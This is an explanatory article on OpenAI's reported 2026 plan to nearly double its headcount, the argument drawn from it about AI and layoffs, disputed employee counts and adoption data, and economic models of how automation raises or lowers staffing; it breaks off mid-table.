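# OpenAI's 2026 hiring plan and the layoffs blamed on AI

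## The March 2026 report and the argument drawn from it

On 21 March 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year. Many other technology companies were cutting jobs at the time, and some of their executives gave AI as a reason. Some commentators argued that AI is probably not replacing workers yet, or not on the scale that the layoff announcements suggest, because the company that makes the best-known AI product still needs thousands more people.

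### What the Financial Times reported

According to Tetley (2026), in a summary for Bloomberg titled *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, the Financial Times learned of the plan from two unnamed people with direct knowledge of it. Most of the new staff would work in product development, engineering, research and sales. OpenAI had also taken more office space in San Francisco, bringing its total there to over a million square feet.

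Some of the recruits would be specialists in what the newspaper called "technical ambassadorship". Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly plans to double its workforce to 8,000 employees* (2026) defined this as helping businesses make better use of OpenAI's tools. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI plans major hiring push as competition intensifies* (2026) added that these specialists would work inside customers' organisations. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026* linked much of the hiring to Frontier, OpenAI's platform for AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), because fitting such a system into a company's routines takes hands-on work on site.

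Other news organisations repeated the figures without being able to check them. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to its story of the same day, *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026, FT reports* (Palyekar, 2026). A longer version, published by Republic World as *OpenAI to Nearly Double Workforce To 8,000 By End-2026* (2026), added that OpenAI had not immediately answered a request for comment. Bloomberg got no immediate answer either. *OpenAI*, an organisation chart by Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy that the technology publication The Information updated on 26 March, also gave the starting figure of roughly 4,500 employees, though that number may or may not be independent of the FT's.

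The 8,000 figure remains unconfirmed. BTW Media's *OpenAI hiring surge reflects shifting workforce in AI era*, which uses data from mid-July, still described it as a reported target on which OpenAI had not commented. OpenAI itself announced one expansion that month, saying it would more than triple the staff at its European headquarters in Dublin to 350, according to The News International's *OpenAI to expand Dublin workforce threefold as European operations grow* (2026). This is consistent with rapid growth, but it adds only slightly more than 230 people, compared with the 3,500 in the Financial Times's account, so it cannot confirm the larger plan.

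### Headcount, hires and growth

The 4,500 and the 8,000 are both headcounts, the number of people a company employs on a given date. The difference, 3,500 people or 78 percent, is net growth, which is everyone who joins minus everyone who leaves. Gross hires include everyone who joins, so they are higher than net growth at any company that loses staff.

Much of the coverage conflated these by repeating that OpenAI would have to hire about 12 people a day to reach its target, a figure that Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* relayed from the Financial Times. There are 285 days from 21 March to the end of the year, and 3,500 divided by 285 is 12.3, so the figure counts weekends and assumes that nobody leaves. On weekdays alone, the rate would be about 17. If 500 people left over those months (an invented number, for illustration), OpenAI would have to hire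 4,000 to reach 8,000, or 14 every calendar day.

Acquisitions also make the headcount harder to interpret. Earlier in March OpenAI had agreed to buy Promptfoo, an AI security startup, and in the week before the report it announced plans to acquire Astral, which makes tools for Python programmers. Employees who join through an acquisition can raise headcount even though OpenAI never advertised a job for them. Job advertisements are a poor guide to growth too, because some vacancies stay empty and others replace someone who has just left. BTW Media found 722 listings on OpenAI's job board on 14 July and pointed out that a vacancy is neither a completed hire nor a measure of net growth.

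### How commentators used the contrast

Layoffs then in the news included those at Amazon, Salesforce, Meta, Ericsson and Oracle, according to Capacity's *OpenAI to double workforce to 8,000 amid industry layoffs* (2026). StartupTalky's *OpenAI's 8,000 Hiring Plan in 2026* (2026) cited industry-wide figures from the tracking website Layoffs.fyi, which had counted 124,201 technology job cuts at about 271 companies in 2025 and 39,482 at 66 companies in 2026 up to that point. These figures count only cuts, and a company on the list may have been hiring in other departments during the same months, so they are not directly comparable with OpenAI's planned net growth.

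Engadget opened by contrasting OpenAI's hiring with the layoffs that other technology companies make year after year, but drew no conclusion from it. A republished version of the Reuters story, *OpenAI to Double Workforce to 8,000 by End of 2026* (2026), went further in its subheading, which presented the new hires as "a counterpoint to the dread of AI-based job cuts".

Futurism, a technology news site that is often critical of the AI industry, made the fullest use of the contrast on 25 March. Its article began by reporting that executives were citing AI as the reason for deep layoffs, and called these "contentious claims" undermined by the technology's persistent shortcomings. It then said that OpenAI was looking to nearly double its staff "instead of mass firing staffers". Most of the article concerned OpenAI's difficulties with its competitors, but near the end it said that the plan, "if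 confirmed", could be "a striking counterpoint" to the story that companies no longer rely on human staff because of AI.

Futurism hedged that sentence with "if confirmed" and "could be". It was also answering an extreme claim, that companies can now do without human staff. A hiring spree at any large AI company counts against that claim, but Futurism's sentence does not directly address the much weaker claim that AI has taken over some of the work at some companies.

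Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026) gave a more mixed reading. It set the hiring against a weak American labour market in which more companies were laying people off or pausing recruitment, often citing AI, and it did not dispute their explanation. But it added that demand for some kinds of labour was also rising. Goldman Sachs researchers had written the week before that the AI boom would increase demand for workers with AI skills, and the construction of data centers was creating manual jobs. On this reading, OpenAI's hiring and other companies' layoffs can be part of the same change, in which some kinds of work grow while others shrink.

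Capacity, a telecoms trade publication, took much the same view more firmly on 23 March. It argued that jobs were "not simply disappearing, but being reshaped". It said companies were hiring specialists in AI, data and engineering while reducing routine positions, and were ending up with smaller, more skilled teams. That conclusion does not fit easily with OpenAI's plan to grow by 78 percent, and the article did not explain the mismatch. Its reading was also far from that of Futurism, which used the plan to question whether AI is behind the layoffs at all, whereas Capacity took it as a sign of which workers companies now want.

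People doubted that AI was the real cause of layoffs before the OpenAI story appeared. In January, the technology writer Anil Dash insisted in *500,000 tech workers have been laid off since ChatGPT was released* (Dash, 2026) that AI taking over their work was not why those half a million people had lost their jobs. For readers who already thought so, the Financial Times report was a vivid example.

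### Exposure and displacement

Economists distinguish between what AI can do and what has happened to the people who used to do that work, but commentators on both sides tend to conflate the two.

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that current AI could do or speed up. If a clerk's week consists of ten tasks of equal length, and AI could do or speed up six of them, the occupation's exposure is 60 percent. It would be 60 percent even if no employer had yet bought the software.

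Displacement means AI does work that people were paid to do, so employers pay fewer people to do it. It can happen without layoffs if a company stops replacing clerks who leave. A company can also displace workers while growing. If AI lets it employ 50 fewer clerks and it hires 80 engineers in the same year, its headcount rises by 30.

High exposure to AI can go along with little displacement. A month after the Financial Times report, OpenAI argued in *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) that AI may be capable of many of an occupation's tasks without eliminating the occupation. Customers may want to deal with a person, an institution may need somebody to hold accountable, or the work may require physical presence and judgment. Lower costs may also raise demand so much that employment in an industry grows even as each worker gets more done. OpenAI sells the technology and has an obvious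 interest in a reassuring answer, but that does not invalidate the distinction between exposure and displacement.

### The argument step by step

The case that people built on the contrast is mostly implicit in the news coverage. Written out, it runs roughly as follows.

1. OpenAI makes some of the most capable AI in the world, and its staff can use new models before anyone else.
2. A company in that position would be among the first to let AI do its own work, and would then need fewer people, or at least no more than it has.
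3. OpenAI instead plans to add about 3,500 people by the end of the year, most of them in product development, engineering, research and sales.
4. So AI cannot yet do those jobs well enough to stand in for the people who hold them.
5. The companies that are laying people off have no better AI than OpenAI has. When their executives name AI as the reason, the real reason probably lies elsewhere.
6. So AI is not yet replacing workers.

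Futurism went from roughly step 3 to roughly step 5 and left the rest to the reader. Step 2 rarely appears in print, but *What's behind OpenAI's massive hiring spree despite being an AI company?*, an undated, anonymous post on the user forum of Latenode, a workflow-automation company, states it outright. It describes an expectation that OpenAI would be the first to automate its internal processes and cut its staff, and asks what the company's continued need for people means for the idea of AI replacing jobs. The post also claims that about 70 percent of OpenAI's employees do non-technical work, a figure that deserves no weight without a source. But the expectation is a natural one, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, encouraged it in January by announcing that the company would grow more slowly because it could do more with fewer people. Briefly's *Sam Altman said OpenAI was planning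 to 'dramatically slow down'* collects his remarks.

Steps 2 and 5 go beyond what the Financial Times reported. Step 2 is a prediction about how a company behaves once it has capable AI. A reader who expects such a company to both use the AI and hire more people will not accept that step 4 follows from step 3. Step 5 applies a finding about one company to all the others, whose staff may do quite different work.

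The conclusion also has a weak and a strong form, and people who repeat the argument do not always make clear which one they mean. The weak form is that when an employer blames AI for job cuts, the public should ask for evidence before believing it. Here OpenAI's plan is a reason for doubt. The weak form is compatible with a good deal of real displacement, provided that employers overstate it.

The strong form of the argument is that no displacement is happening. This covers every employer and every occupation, including work such as translation or call-centre service that was not among the hires the Financial Times listed, so a single well-documented case would refute it. A more careful version is that displacement is still too small to show up in total employment, and settling that would take much more evidence.

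Testing the weak form means checking whether AI was doing the work at the companies that blamed it when the people left. For the strong form, researchers would have to compare employment, overall and by occupation, with what it would have been without AI. One form can even be right about a layoff and the other wrong. A company may cut jobs because it expects AI to do the work later, which is called an anticipatory layoff. Its executives are then sincere when they name AI, so a doubter who suspects a cover story is wrong, even though AI has so far displaced nobody there.

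Altman accepts the weak form and rejects the strong one. In remarks that Capacity quoted, he described some companies as "AI washing", meaning that they blame AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, and in the same sentence said there is also "real displacement by AI of different kinds of jobs".

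## OpenAI as a case: why it hired and how far it got

### Altman's promise to grow more slowly

On 26 January 2026, eight weeks before the Financial Times report, Altman held a livestreamed town hall for developers. He said OpenAI was planning to "dramatically slow down how quickly we grow" because it expected to do much more with fewer people, according to *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers* (Tarre, 2026). He also warned that companies slow to adopt AI would eventually lose to "a fully AI company", one without the internal rules that stop big firms from using the technology.

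Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Slashing Its Hiring Pace*, quoted a longer explanation. Altman did not want to hire "super aggressively", then discover that AI could do a lot of the work and have an uncomfortable conversation with the people he no longer needed, so he said OpenAI should "hire more slowly but keep hiring". This was a precaution based on what AI might soon do, the hiring equivalent of an anticipatory layoff. Altman did not claim that AI had already taken over the jobs OpenAI would otherwise have filled.

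Tangermann suspected that the real reason was money. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars each quarter while planning to spend well over $1 trillion on data centers. A company in that position has grounds to hire less, regardless of what its AI can do.

Whether the March plan contradicts Altman's remarks depends on how fast OpenAI was already growing. *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, by Pasricha, reports that it had 375 employees in February 2023 and 770 later that year. On 22 January 2026, four days before the town hall, the organisation chart by Palazzolo and colleagues put the number at roughly 4,000. Headcount had grown about fivefold from 770 in a little over two years, roughly doubling each year.

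The March plan would have kept up that pace. Growing from 4,000 employees in January to 8,000 in December is another doubling, and growing from 4,500 to 8,000 in 285 days is equivalent to 109 percent a year. The plan would have added many more people than in earlier years, about 4,000 net in 2026 compared with roughly 1,500 a year before.

So the two statements do conflict. Although "keep hiring" fits almost any plan, "dramatically slow down" does not fit this one, unless Altman was comparing it with an even faster plan that OpenAI never published. It seems more likely that OpenAI changed its mind. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion in new investment on 27 February and put weekly users of Codex, the company's coding tool, at 1.6 million, more than three times the number at the start of the year. If Tangermann was right that OpenAI held back in January because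 it was short of money, the new investment would help explain why the restraint ended so soon.

### What the new staff were for

OpenAI wanted more of its revenue to come from businesses. Corporate customers brought in roughly 40 percent of it in March, and the company expected that share to reach about half by the end of the year, according to the technology site TechSpot. Consumers can subscribe to ChatGPT without talking to anyone at OpenAI, but a bank that wants AI agents to work with its own records needs someone to negotiate the contract, connect the systems and train the staff.

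The "technical ambassadors" in the Financial Times report were to do much of this work. TechSpot compared the role to the embedded engineers of Palantir, a data-analysis company that popularised placing its own technical staff inside customers' organisations. To share the work, OpenAI had also formed a Frontier Alliance with consulting firms such as McKinsey, as The Decoder noted, and was exploring a joint venture with private equity firms that would bring its tools into the companies they own. Consultants who install OpenAI's products do not count towards its headcount, so the 3,500 would understate the number of people working to get those products into use.

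OpenAI's other priority was coding, where it was trying to catch up with Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on paying business customers and had done unusually well with Claude Code, its tool for programmers. TechSpot relayed reports that Anthropic had been adding around $1 billion a week to its annualised revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) since January. A source told the Financial Times, as quoted by Futurism, that OpenAI had "kind of rotated on its axis" after the success of such coding models.

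Late in 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and urged employees to focus on the core products. In March Fidji Simo, who ran the applications business, told them to stop being distracted by "side quests" and to get productivity right, above all for businesses. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Beefs Up Staff to Take on Claude* reports her message, citing the Wall Street Journal. Simo was also leading a project to combine ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's web browser into one desktop application. OpenAI was dropping projects in the same month that it was planning to nearly double its staff, so it cannot have been hiring simply to expand everything it did.

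The senior appointments that followed fit these aims. *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by June OpenAI had recruited the global marketing chief of ServiceNow, a business software company; the head of Google Cloud's worldwide partner programmes; a prominent AI researcher from Meta; and the creator of OpenClaw, a popular personal AI agent. But without a breakdown of the 3,500 by job, it is impossible to tell whether OpenAI mainly wanted people to build its products or to sell and install them.

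### The dispute over Ramp's data

Many reports explained the hiring with a statistic from Ramp, a payments company that can see which AI services its business customers pay for. In *How did Anthropic do it?*, which covers February, Ramp's lead economist Ara Kharazian wrote that Anthropic was winning about 70 percent of "head-to-head matchups" with OpenAI among businesses buying AI services for the first time, or about 2.3 customers for every one OpenAI won.

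News reports gave other figures. TechSpot and PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, reported that first-time buyers were choosing Anthropic three times as often as OpenAI, which would be a 75 percent share. The newspaper may have rounded up or used a different cut of the data. Engadget misread the 70 percent share as businesses being 70 percent more likely to choose Anthropic, but that ratio of 1.7 to 1 would be a share of only 63 percent. In May, Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) put Anthropic at more than 73 percent of first-time buyers' spending. That figure measures money instead of customers, so both it and Ramp's 70 percent can be correct.

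These figures concern new customers. Among all businesses in Ramp's data, OpenAI still led in February, although it had just had the largest one-month fall Ramp had recorded for any AI developer. Anthropic's share had risen from about one business in 25 to nearly one in four within a year. Anthropic took the lead in April, with 34.4 percent of businesses to OpenAI's 32.3 percent, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*.

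An OpenAI spokesperson called it "insane" to derive market share from Ramp's credit card data and compared it to calculating global lemon sales from a child's lemonade stand. The spokesperson said large companies do not put multimillion-dollar contracts on a credit card and probably do not use Ramp at all.

The point about credit cards is weak because Ramp also counts payments by invoice. The point about who uses Ramp is much stronger, since its more than 50,000 customers are not a random sample of businesses. A measure of adoption also gives a ten-person startup the same weight as a multinational, so OpenAI could lose most of the startups and still earn more from businesses overall. In May, Axios noted that OpenAI had previously said it was on pace to take in more revenue than Anthropic that year.

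Ramp's data are more useful for showing the direction of change, because Ramp applies the same method to its customers every month and the shift towards Anthropic was large. The explanation of the hiring does not depend on these data, because Altman's "code red" and Simo's message about "side quests" are evidence from inside the company that its leaders felt under pressure.

Kharazian also judged Claude Code and Codex to be roughly comparable products, with Codex cheaper, and guessed that Anthropic was winning partly because it had become fashionable. If he was right about the products, a better model might not have stopped OpenAI from losing customers. Hiring the salespeople and on-site specialists OpenAI wanted is a sensible response to that problem, even for a company with excellent AI.

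### The hiring rate and its cost

If about 10 percent of staff left in a year, OpenAI would lose roughly 500 people by the end of December and need the 14 gross hires a day already mentioned. If 20 percent left, it would need nearly 4,500 gross hires, or 16 a day.

OpenAI's British subsidiary spent £258 million on an average of 110 employees in 2025, according to Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*. That is about £2.3 million per person, including about £1.5 million in share awards and £794,000 in salary. If all 3,500 additional employees cost as much, OpenAI's annual staff costs would rise by about £8.2 billion, including about £2.9 billion in costs other than shares.

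That is probably too high for the typical recruit, because the figure comes from a small and unusual group of 110 people in a subsidiary that does research as well as sales. But Anthropic's pay is in a similar range. It spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Even divided among everyone it employed at the end of September, that is almost $600,000 each for six months.

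OpenAI pays so much per employee, and can use its own models at cost, that it would save a great deal by giving the work to software. If it still planned to hire thousands of people, its managers presumably did not think the models could fill those jobs. This is fairly good evidence that, as of March 2026, the models could not do whole jobs in product development, engineering, research and sales. It is much weaker evidence about the tasks within those jobs, since OpenAI might hire an engineer and have AI write most of that engineer's code.

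### How far OpenAI got

It is not publicly known whether OpenAI is on course for 8,000 employees. No count for autumn or December 2026 has turned up, and the mid-year figures differ widely. On 16 July, the chart on The Information still showed roughly 4,500 employees. *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* (2026), a profile by the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, gave 10,021 for June, which would mean OpenAI had passed its target six months early.

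Press figures have long differed from Revelio Labs' figures. The table compares each press figure with Revelio Labs' figure for the nearest quarter.

| Date of press figure | Press figure | Source | Revelio Labs estimate | Revelio Labs divided by press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 770 | Pasricha | 3,124 | 4.1 |
| 22 January 2026 | about 4,000 | Palazzolo and colleagues | 7,450 | 1.9 |
| 21 March 2026 | about 4,500 | Tetley | 8,532 | 1.9 |
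| 16 July 2026 | about 4,500 | The Information | 10,021 | 2.2 |

Revelio Labs uses public professional data, such as profiles in which people name their own employer. OpenAI doesn't have to confirm these entries, so a contractor who rates chatbot answers for an outside firm can list OpenAI as an employer, and someone who left a year ago can still have it on an outdated profile.

Several details of the profile suggest that it includes many such people. It classifies OpenAI as a financial services company and puts more than a third of the staff in finance and operations. It lists 427 employees in South Asia, with a median salary of $13,000, and another 102 in sub-Saharan Africa. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* (2025), a separate profile of another OpenAI entity, lists only 464 employees in December 2025. The 10,021 figure is therefore not evidence that OpenAI passed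 8,000.

The July figure of 4,500 may be out of date. The date on The Information's chart is that of its last update, which may have changed the names of executives and left the employee count as it was in March. If the count was current, OpenAI had added almost nobody in four months, which is hard to believe of a company that in April leased a London office with room for 544 people when it had roughly 200 in the city. It would also have needed about 21 net additions a day to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. The chart also mentions the departures of senior technical and research leaders in recent years, but these were too few to visibly affect the total.

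Revelio Labs' series may still be a useful guide to growth, provided that the share of people wrongly included stays about the same from one quarter to the next. Its count rose by 15 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and 17 percent in the second, close to the 16 percent in the last quarter of 2025, with no sign of the slowdown that Altman announced. Applying the second-quarter rise to the March headcount of 4,500 gives nearly 5,300 at the end of June. A steady climb towards 8,000 would have required about 5,700 by then, so on this estimate OpenAI was growing quickly but was somewhat behind schedule. The estimate is rough because the ratio between the two sets of figures in the table fell by half between 2023 and 2026.

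Job advertisements show only that recruitment continued. *OpenAI hiring trends* (2026), from the anonymous tracking site FirstIn, counted 749 open positions on 21 August, close to the 722 that BTW Media found in July. One of those positions, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for 3.2 years, so some of the listings are probably open calls for applicants that don't each represent a single vacancy.

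A stock market listing would have shown how many people OpenAI employs, because companies normally state this in the documents they publish for investors. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, but in September Altman ruled one out for 2026, giving AI safety as the reason. Critics suspected that OpenAI's finances also played a part. Ingham reported in October that OpenAI was seeking another $30 billion from investors and was projected to burn through almost $280 billion by 2030. Those projections might be a reason to hire more slowly, but there is no evidence that they led OpenAI to abandon the March plan.

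### Anthropic's headcount

Anthropic published a prospectus in October as it prepared for a stock market listing, so its figures are more reliable than OpenAI's. It had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to the registration filing cited by EconoTimes. Pasricha reported that it grew from 85 employees to 300 during 2023. By November 2024 it had about 950 and was deliberately slowing its hiring, according to Contrary Research, which publishes profiles of private companies for investors. Over the next 22 months its headcount grew more than fivefold, or about two and a half times per year. Both companies meant to hire more slowly at some point, but Anthropic clearly did not do so for long.

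Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than its staff. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion, about 14 times as much as a year earlier. Its revenue per employee over the 12 months to September was $6.6 million, slightly below chip designer Nvidia's $7.2 million, according to Fried (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*.

Revenue per employee depends heavily on the kind of business, as the research group Epoch AI cautions, so Anthropic's figure doesn't prove that its AI does the work of thousands of additional employees. Supermicro, which ranks third in the chart that Fried reproduces with $5.6 million per employee, makes servers, expensive machines that a fairly small workforce can sell in large numbers. Anthropic likewise sells the output of costly computers, and it has committed to spending $637 billion on computing, so its revenue could rise enormously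 without any of its employees working faster.

The comparison between companies is also approximate, because Fried's chart divides the last 12 months of revenue by the most recent annual headcount. If a company is hiring quickly, the result depends a good deal on when it last counted its staff.

### What a fast-growing company can show

OpenAI and Anthropic are good evidence against the claim that a business with the best AI can already do without additional skilled staff. Anthropic's filing is the stronger evidence because it reports people actually employed, whereas the Financial Times reported a plan. That plan dates from March 2026 and reflects what managers believed then about the models they had or soon expected to have, and models improved during the year.

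Headcount does not show how many people a company would have employed without AI. Suppose OpenAI reaches 8,000 employees, and would have needed 10,000 to do the same work without AI. AI would then be doing the work of 2,000 people, but an outsider would see only that the company had added 3,500. The outsider would see the same growth if AI had saved no labour. To tell the two cases apart, the outsider would want to compare OpenAI with a similar company that was growing as fast but did not use AI. Anthropic cannot serve as that comparison because it uses its own models too.

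The growth of an AI company also does not rule out job losses elsewhere. A technical ambassador might spend six months at an insurance company setting up AI agents that handle claims. The insurer might then employ fewer claims clerks, in which case OpenAI's hire has contributed to displacement, or it might keep its clerks and settle claims faster. OpenAI's headcount would be the same either way, so determining whether jobs were displaced requires evidence about the insurer.

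## Economic theory: when AI raises or lowers staffing

An insurer that installs OpenAI's agents may end up with fewer claims clerks, the same number, or more. The result depends on which of the clerks' tasks the software takes over and how much more business the insurer wins once its costs fall. Economic theory explains how both factors can differ so much between OpenAI and its customers.

### Tasks lost and tasks gained

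Economists most often use the framework from Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019). *Automation and New Tasks* treats production as a range of tasks, and firms assign each task either to workers or to capital, which includes software. Automation moves some tasks from workers to capital, and new technology can also create tasks that only people do well. These changes have three effects on the demand for labour.

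- **The displacement effect** is the work people lose on the automated tasks themselves. At OpenAI, Codex might write the software tests that an engineer used to write. At the insurer, an agent might read the claim forms that clerks used to read.
- **The productivity effect** works in the opposite direction. Automation lowers costs, so the firm can sell more and needs more people for the tasks that remain. OpenAI might finish products sooner and need more salespeople, while the insurer might cut its premiums, sell more policies and need more investigators for suspicious claims.
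- **The reinstatement effect** comes from new tasks. OpenAI's technical ambassadors do work that hardly existed a few years ago, and the insurer might need someone to audit the agent's decisions.

In this model, new tasks always raise the demand for labour, but automation can raise or lower it. Suppose the insurer adds $100 million of value a year and pays 60 percent of it in wages, and automation then cuts that share to 50 percent. If value added grows to $110 million, the wage bill falls from $60 million to $55 million. If it grows to $130 million, the wage bill rises to $65 million.

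Mediocre AI can therefore be worse for employment than excellent AI. If a clerk costs $30 per claim and software costs $28, the insurer has a reason to replace the clerk but saves only $2 per claim, which is too little to pay for much expansion. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such tools "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. They were writing in 2019 about much weaker systems, but the point still matters for the argument that Futurism and others made, because AI's shortcomings do not rule out that employers are replacing people with it.

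Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* that firms want fewer people in an occupation when AI can do more of its tasks on average. The drop in demand is smaller if AI affects only a few of the tasks, because workers can shift their effort to the others.

Spending can also move between industries, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call the composition effect. When American farms mechanised, labour's share of agricultural value added fell from 33 percent to 17 percent between about 1850 and 1870. Total demand for labour still grew, partly because activity moved to manufacturing, which used more labour. A shift of spending towards AI companies might reduce demand for labour, because so much of their cost is computing.

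The balance between displacement and new tasks has varied over time. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that from 1947 to 1987 displacement reduced American labour demand by 0.48 percent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017 the figures were 0.70 percent and 0.35 percent. These estimates are indirect, because they inferred both effects from changes in labour's share of each industry's value added that wages and capital costs could not explain.

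### How demand determines staffing

*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) uses a simpler model to study manufacturing, with one industry in which labour is the only cost. The model shows when the productivity effect is large enough to save jobs.

1. Output is Q = A·L, where L is the number of workers and A is output per worker.
2. Competition pushes the price down to the labour cost of one unit, so p = w/A, where w is the wage.
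3. Customers buy Q = k·p^(−ε). Here k is the size of the market and ε is the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one percent.
4. Output must equal sales, so A·L = k·(w/A)^(−ε), and therefore L = k·w^(−ε)·A^(ε−1).

If the wage and the size of the market stay the same, staffing is proportional to A^(ε−1). Higher productivity adds jobs if ε is above 1 and removes them if it is below 1.

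Suppose AI raises output per worker by 25 percent. That is realistic, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts most productivity gains measured in real workplaces between 15 and 30 percent. Four people can now do the work of five, and the price of their output falls by 20 percent.

| Elasticity of demand | Change in output | Change in staffing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +12% | −11% |
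| 1 | +25% | none |
| 2 | +56% | +25% |

The same AI can therefore add jobs at one company and remove them at another. The number of car accidents doesn't rise when claims handling gets cheaper, so the insurer's demand for claims handling is probably inelastic. Demand for AI services is probably much more elastic, because businesses keep finding new uses for them as they get cheaper. OpenAI's market is also growing for reasons unrelated to its own productivity, such as better models. This growth raises k in the formula, which adds staff at any elasticity.

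Elasticity also changes over time. Bessen's rough estimates for cotton cloth fall from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995, for steel from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982, and for cars from 6.77 in 1910 to 0.15 in 2007. When cloth was expensive, most people had many unmet uses for it. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so employment grew. Once people had all the cloth they wanted, further price cuts hardly increased sales. American manufacturers of woven cotton and synthetic fabrics employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though foreign competition explains some of that fall.

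Software still seems to be in the growth phase. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) calculated that output per American developer grew by 6.0 percent a year from 2022 to 2025, while total software output grew by about 9.3 percent a year. If lower prices were the only reason for the extra sales, the price elasticity of demand would be about 1.5. The true figure may well be lower, because other things also increase demand. Bessen expects developer jobs to decline if customers stop wanting new or better software, or if AI can produce it without human labour.

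It is unclear whether other office work resembles software or late twentieth-century cloth. Optimists cite the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines increased the total use of coal. Cheaper legal memos and consulting presentations might meet large unmet needs in the same way, or clients might already have most of what they want (Fortune, April 2026). The article's two precedents are discouraging. Cash machines did not increase the number of bank tellers in the long run, and accounting software eliminated many bookkeeping jobs even as the accounting industry grew.

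### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the insurer passes its savings on to customers by cutting premiums in proportion to costs, as it would with a constant percentage markup. If it instead keeps premiums unchanged and takes the savings as profit, it sells no more policies and needs 20 percent fewer clerks, whatever the elasticity of demand.

Labour is also rarely the only cost. Suppose wages are half of the insurer's costs and other costs per policy stay the same. A 25 percent rise in productivity then lowers the total cost per policy by only 10 percent. With an elasticity of 2, staffing falls by about 1 percent instead of rising by 25 percent. Elasticity would have to be about 2.1, rather than 1, to prevent job losses. Job losses are therefore more likely in industries where labour is a smaller share of costs.

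Speeding up one task does not always increase finished output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that large gains in coding led to much smaller gains in released software, because people still had to do the other steps. The number of new apps rose moderately, but total app usage did not rise. In such a company, A increases by much less than a test of coding speed would suggest, so AI has less effect on staffing in either direction.

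The most important assumption is that AI makes workers more productive instead of replacing them. If software does the entire job, higher sales create no additional work for people. Bessen found that full replacement was rare. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, only elevator operators had disappeared mainly because of automation by 2010. But Bessen limited this reasoning to the next ten or twenty years, and AI has improved a great deal since 2019.

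*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates what happens when AI systems fill whole positions. With an elasticity of 1.5, which would add jobs in the simple formula, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points. With an elasticity of 8, it rises by only 0.3 points because firms create enough new positions for both people and AI. AI does about a third of the work in both cases. Even in the low-elasticity case, 13.0 of the 21.6 jobs people lose come from reduced hiring and 8.6 from layoffs, so a count of layoffs would miss most of the displacement.

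### One company's sales and the whole market's

A company can grow by taking customers from its competitors, even if the market barely grows. For example, ten call-centre firms might each have 100 employees who handle 100 contracts. One uses AI to raise output per worker by 25 percent, cuts its price and doubles its business to 200 contracts. It now needs 160 employees, so it hires 60. If lower prices have increased the total market by only 20 contracts, the other nine firms have lost 80 contracts and 80 jobs, so the industry employs 20 fewer people overall.

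*Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found this pattern among 55,390 French manufacturers between 2010 and 2015. The 598 firms that bought robots increased employment by about 11 percent relative to similar firms that did not, but firms whose competitors bought robots shrank. Overall, the spread of robots was associated with a 3.2 percent fall in industry employment, combining a 0.7 percent gain at the adopters with a 3.9 percent loss at their competitors.

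Robots are not AI, and firms already about to expand may have been more likely to buy them. The calculation also leaves out jobs that cheaper goods may have created in other industries. Still, the calculation is a good reason not to infer a technology's effect from the companies that use it most successfully. OpenAI and Anthropic are extreme examples, and some of their revenue may come from businesses that would otherwise have paid an outsourcing firm or software supplier.

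Layoffs can also reduce demand by taking income away from customers. The simple formula ignores this, which is reasonable for one small industry but not if many employers cut jobs at once. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models an industry whose workers buy its products. Suppose a worker costs $100 a day and AI can do the work for $30, so the employer saves $70. The worker recovers $30 of the lost wages from other sources and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses $35 in sales, but if it has ten equal firms, the firm that replaced the worker loses only $3.50.

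Each firm has a reason to automate more than would be best for the industry's total profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas calculate that, with these costs and very many competitors, firms automate twice as much as would be best. Their basic model assumes that owners spend none of their extra profits in the industry, but they argue that the problem remains when they relax this assumption. If they are right, an AI supplier could prosper and hire while its customers became worse off as a group.

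### Four routes from AI to a layoff

When an employer names AI as the reason for a layoff, AI may already be doing the work, or the employer may expect it to do so later. The employer may instead be cutting payroll to pay for computing, or using AI as an excuse. These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens next.

| Reason for the cut | Output soon afterwards | Later hiring | Rehiring for the same work |
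|---|---|---|---|
| AI does the work now | Holds up or grows | Mostly in other roles | Rare |
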